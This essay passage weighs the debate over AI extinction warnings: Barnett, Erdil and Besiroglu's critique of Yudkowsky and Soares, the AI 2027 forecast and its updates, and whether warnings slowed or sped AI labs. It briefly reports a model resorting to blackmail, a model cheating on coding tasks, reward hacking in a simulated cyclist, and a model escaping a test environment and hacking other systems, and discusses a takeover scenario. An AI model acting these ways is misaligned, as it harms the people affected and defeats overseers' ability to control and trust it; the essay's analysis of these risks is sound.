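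In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this lack of evidence their main complaint against Yudkowsky and Soares. The three founded the AI company Mechanize, and they say their critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world. They argue that a theory of how training shapes an AI's motives should also yield predictions about present models, and that a theory that yields them only for superintelligence is "functionally unfalsifiable". They don't demand an existing hostile superintelligence as proof.

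Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence from present models, including an Anthropic model that resorted to blackmail, another that cheated on coding tasks, and xAI's Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They say such cases are what one would expect if AI systems had alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are familiar human failings, and also rare. They object even more to the claim that friendly behaviour proves little because developers trained the models to seem friendly. By that reasoning, they say, a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, and they call the whole method "more theology than science".

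Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about the essay by Barnett and colleagues. One objected that dangerous behaviour might not appear until models are very capable, so people have to reason about it beforehand. Another thought it hardly matters whether an AI's drives are alien, because a superintelligent human with ordinary selfishness would also be dangerous. A third defended the essay and denied that Yudkowsky deserves credit for predicting how models misbehave. In 1998 researchers had already trained a simulated cyclist by rewarding it for riding towards a goal without punishing it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles.

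"Unfalsifiable" is not quite the right word, because Yudkowsky and Soares would be proved wrong if someone built a superintelligence with present methods and everyone lived. But that test is safe only if they are wrong. The essay's request for earlier predictions, which Maimonides also required of any new prophet, is better founded. But many pessimists also expect weak models to behave well, so such behaviour can't settle the matter in the optimists' favour either.

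The main disagreement is about whether "fix on failure" will work for AI. Barnett and colleagues point out that engineers made cars and planes safe by building them and fixing what went wrong. They expect a long middle period in which AI systems are about as hard to control as Microsoft, which nobody can just switch off but which can't take over the world. People could learn from mistakes during that time. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that whatever people learn from weak systems must work the first time on one that could kill them. Both sides could make the dispute easier to judge by saying now what they expect to see in that middle period and which observations would change their minds.

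### A forecast with dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) made predictions that others could check. It describes year by year how companies might automate AI research and lose control of the resulting systems. It has two endings, a "race" in which AI wipes out humanity and a "slowdown" in which people keep control.

AI 2027 presents its scenario as a forecast, not as a warning meant to prevent what it describes. The foreword gives the goal as "predictive accuracy" and calls the scenario "not a recommendation or exhortation". But the slowdown ending was added to show "a more hopeful way things could end", and prizes were planned for the best alternative scenarios. AI 2027 was also intended to start a conversation about "how to steer toward positive futures". The inclusion of a second ending suggests that AI 2027 does not treat the outcome as fixed.

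After its title caused confusion, AI 2027 added a note in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been its single most likely year for human-level AI, while its medians, the dates by which it gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving, were later. In the version that Palladium quotes, the medians ranged from 2028 to 2032. The note was added before 2027 had come, and AI 2027 says a footnote in the original had explained the same thing. The note therefore differs from the second count of days at the end of Daniel, which may replace a date that had passed.

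Their forecasts have since moved in both directions. FutureSearch, whose forecasters had studied the group's models, found that several of the authors' dates moved later during 2025 and two moved earlier again in early 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own first-year forecasts, puts progress on measurable predictions at about 65 per cent of the forecast pace. At that rate, a year of the scenario would take about eighteen months.

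In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had brought forward his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means an AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the overall pace at 70 to 90 per cent.

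The largest change came on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. By that measure, real-world progress was five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown".

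METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, so the five months are uncertain. They also concern one measure, while the earlier percentages covered many. Even so, this is a good record for such a detailed forecast, which was made before the events it predicted. The record gives people reason to take the forecasters seriously about speed, but it doesn't test whether a superhuman AI would turn on people, just as the angel's accurate account of past wars in Daniel was no guide to how Antiochus would die.

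The phrase about a slowdown makes the forecast conditional. If governments slow AI development and the predicted events don't happen in 2027, the forecasters will not have been wrong. But they need to say beforehand how much slowing would count, or they could use a delay of even a few weeks as an excuse.

### Have the warnings changed what people do?

The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) introduces a podcast interview with Soares by recalling the alarm of 2023, when tens of thousands of people signed the pause letter and politicians drafted bills to restrict the most powerful models, but then "we moved on". Draft bills have no legal force, and no leading lab announced the six-month pause the letter requested.

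Company safety rules are better evidence that warnings can work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no catastrophe to react to when they adopted theirs, so they must have been responding to predictions of danger, or at least to people who believed them. But Anthropic has since dropped its promise to pause even if its competitors didn't, which was the part likely to hurt it most.

OpenAI gave up more by pausing training of its most capable models in September 2026 than it would have by signing a letter. But by then one of its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked other systems, so the company's managers had reasons to stop that didn't depend on anyone's book. Anthropic's decisions in November to hold back new releases and delay its next training run look more like a response to expected danger, because Amodei had been warning of much worse to come. They also followed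 months of incidents and criticism, so we can't say whether the expected danger, the incidents or the criticism moved him.

Incidents and warnings can also reinforce each other. Thomas describes how early failures helped make people take the year 2000 problem seriously. In 1992 a 104-year-old woman in Minnesota was invited to join a class for four-year-olds because a computer had read her birth year, 88, as 1988. The mistake was funny, but it worried anyone who had heard what might happen in 2000. In the same way, someone who has never heard of loss of control may see an escaped model as an ordinary security fault. If warnings persuade people only when an accident backs them up, the people giving them need an accident that is frightening but survivable.

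### Did the warnings speed AI up?

The strongest evidence that warnings have changed conduct suggests that they encouraged the development they warned against. Yudkowsky had a part in DeepMind's first funding and in the founding of OpenAI, and worry about safety then led some of OpenAI's staff to leave and start Anthropic. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic is now advancing at about twice its previous speed.

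Landau-Taylor goes further and says that Yudkowsky's predictions inspired Altman, Musk and Amodei to create their labs. He offers no evidence, but suggests how it could have happened. People had imagined murderous machines for a century, and the new warnings added serious arguments that superintelligence was possible and might come soon. An ambitious listener could accept those arguments and reject the danger, or could decide that the danger made it urgent for a responsible person to build superintelligence first. The warnings could have had either effect without being meant as advertising.

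This would make the warnings only partly self-fulfilling. They may have made it more likely that someone builds superintelligence soon, but that would not make superintelligence deadly, whereas the rumour about Merton's bank did make a sound bank fail. If Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong about what happens once someone builds it, the warnings will have hastened something that people can survive.

The usual objection is that companies would have built advanced AI anyway. Researchers at Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017 while working on translation, and the chips that train such models descend from ones made for video games. Neither development depended on warnings about extinction. On this view, the warnings mainly affected who leads the field and perhaps brought its progress forward by a few years.

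Those could still be important effects. A few more years might have given researchers time to work on alignment, although they would have had only weaker models to study. Without the warnings, the leading companies might have been run by people who had never thought about the danger. But if AI would have been developed without the warnings, safety policies might also have come without them, after the first bad accidents.

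The evidence is lopsided. Journalists have written about the motives of people who were drawn to AI by the warnings and founded famous companies, but hardly anyone has asked the people who were put off why they took other jobs.
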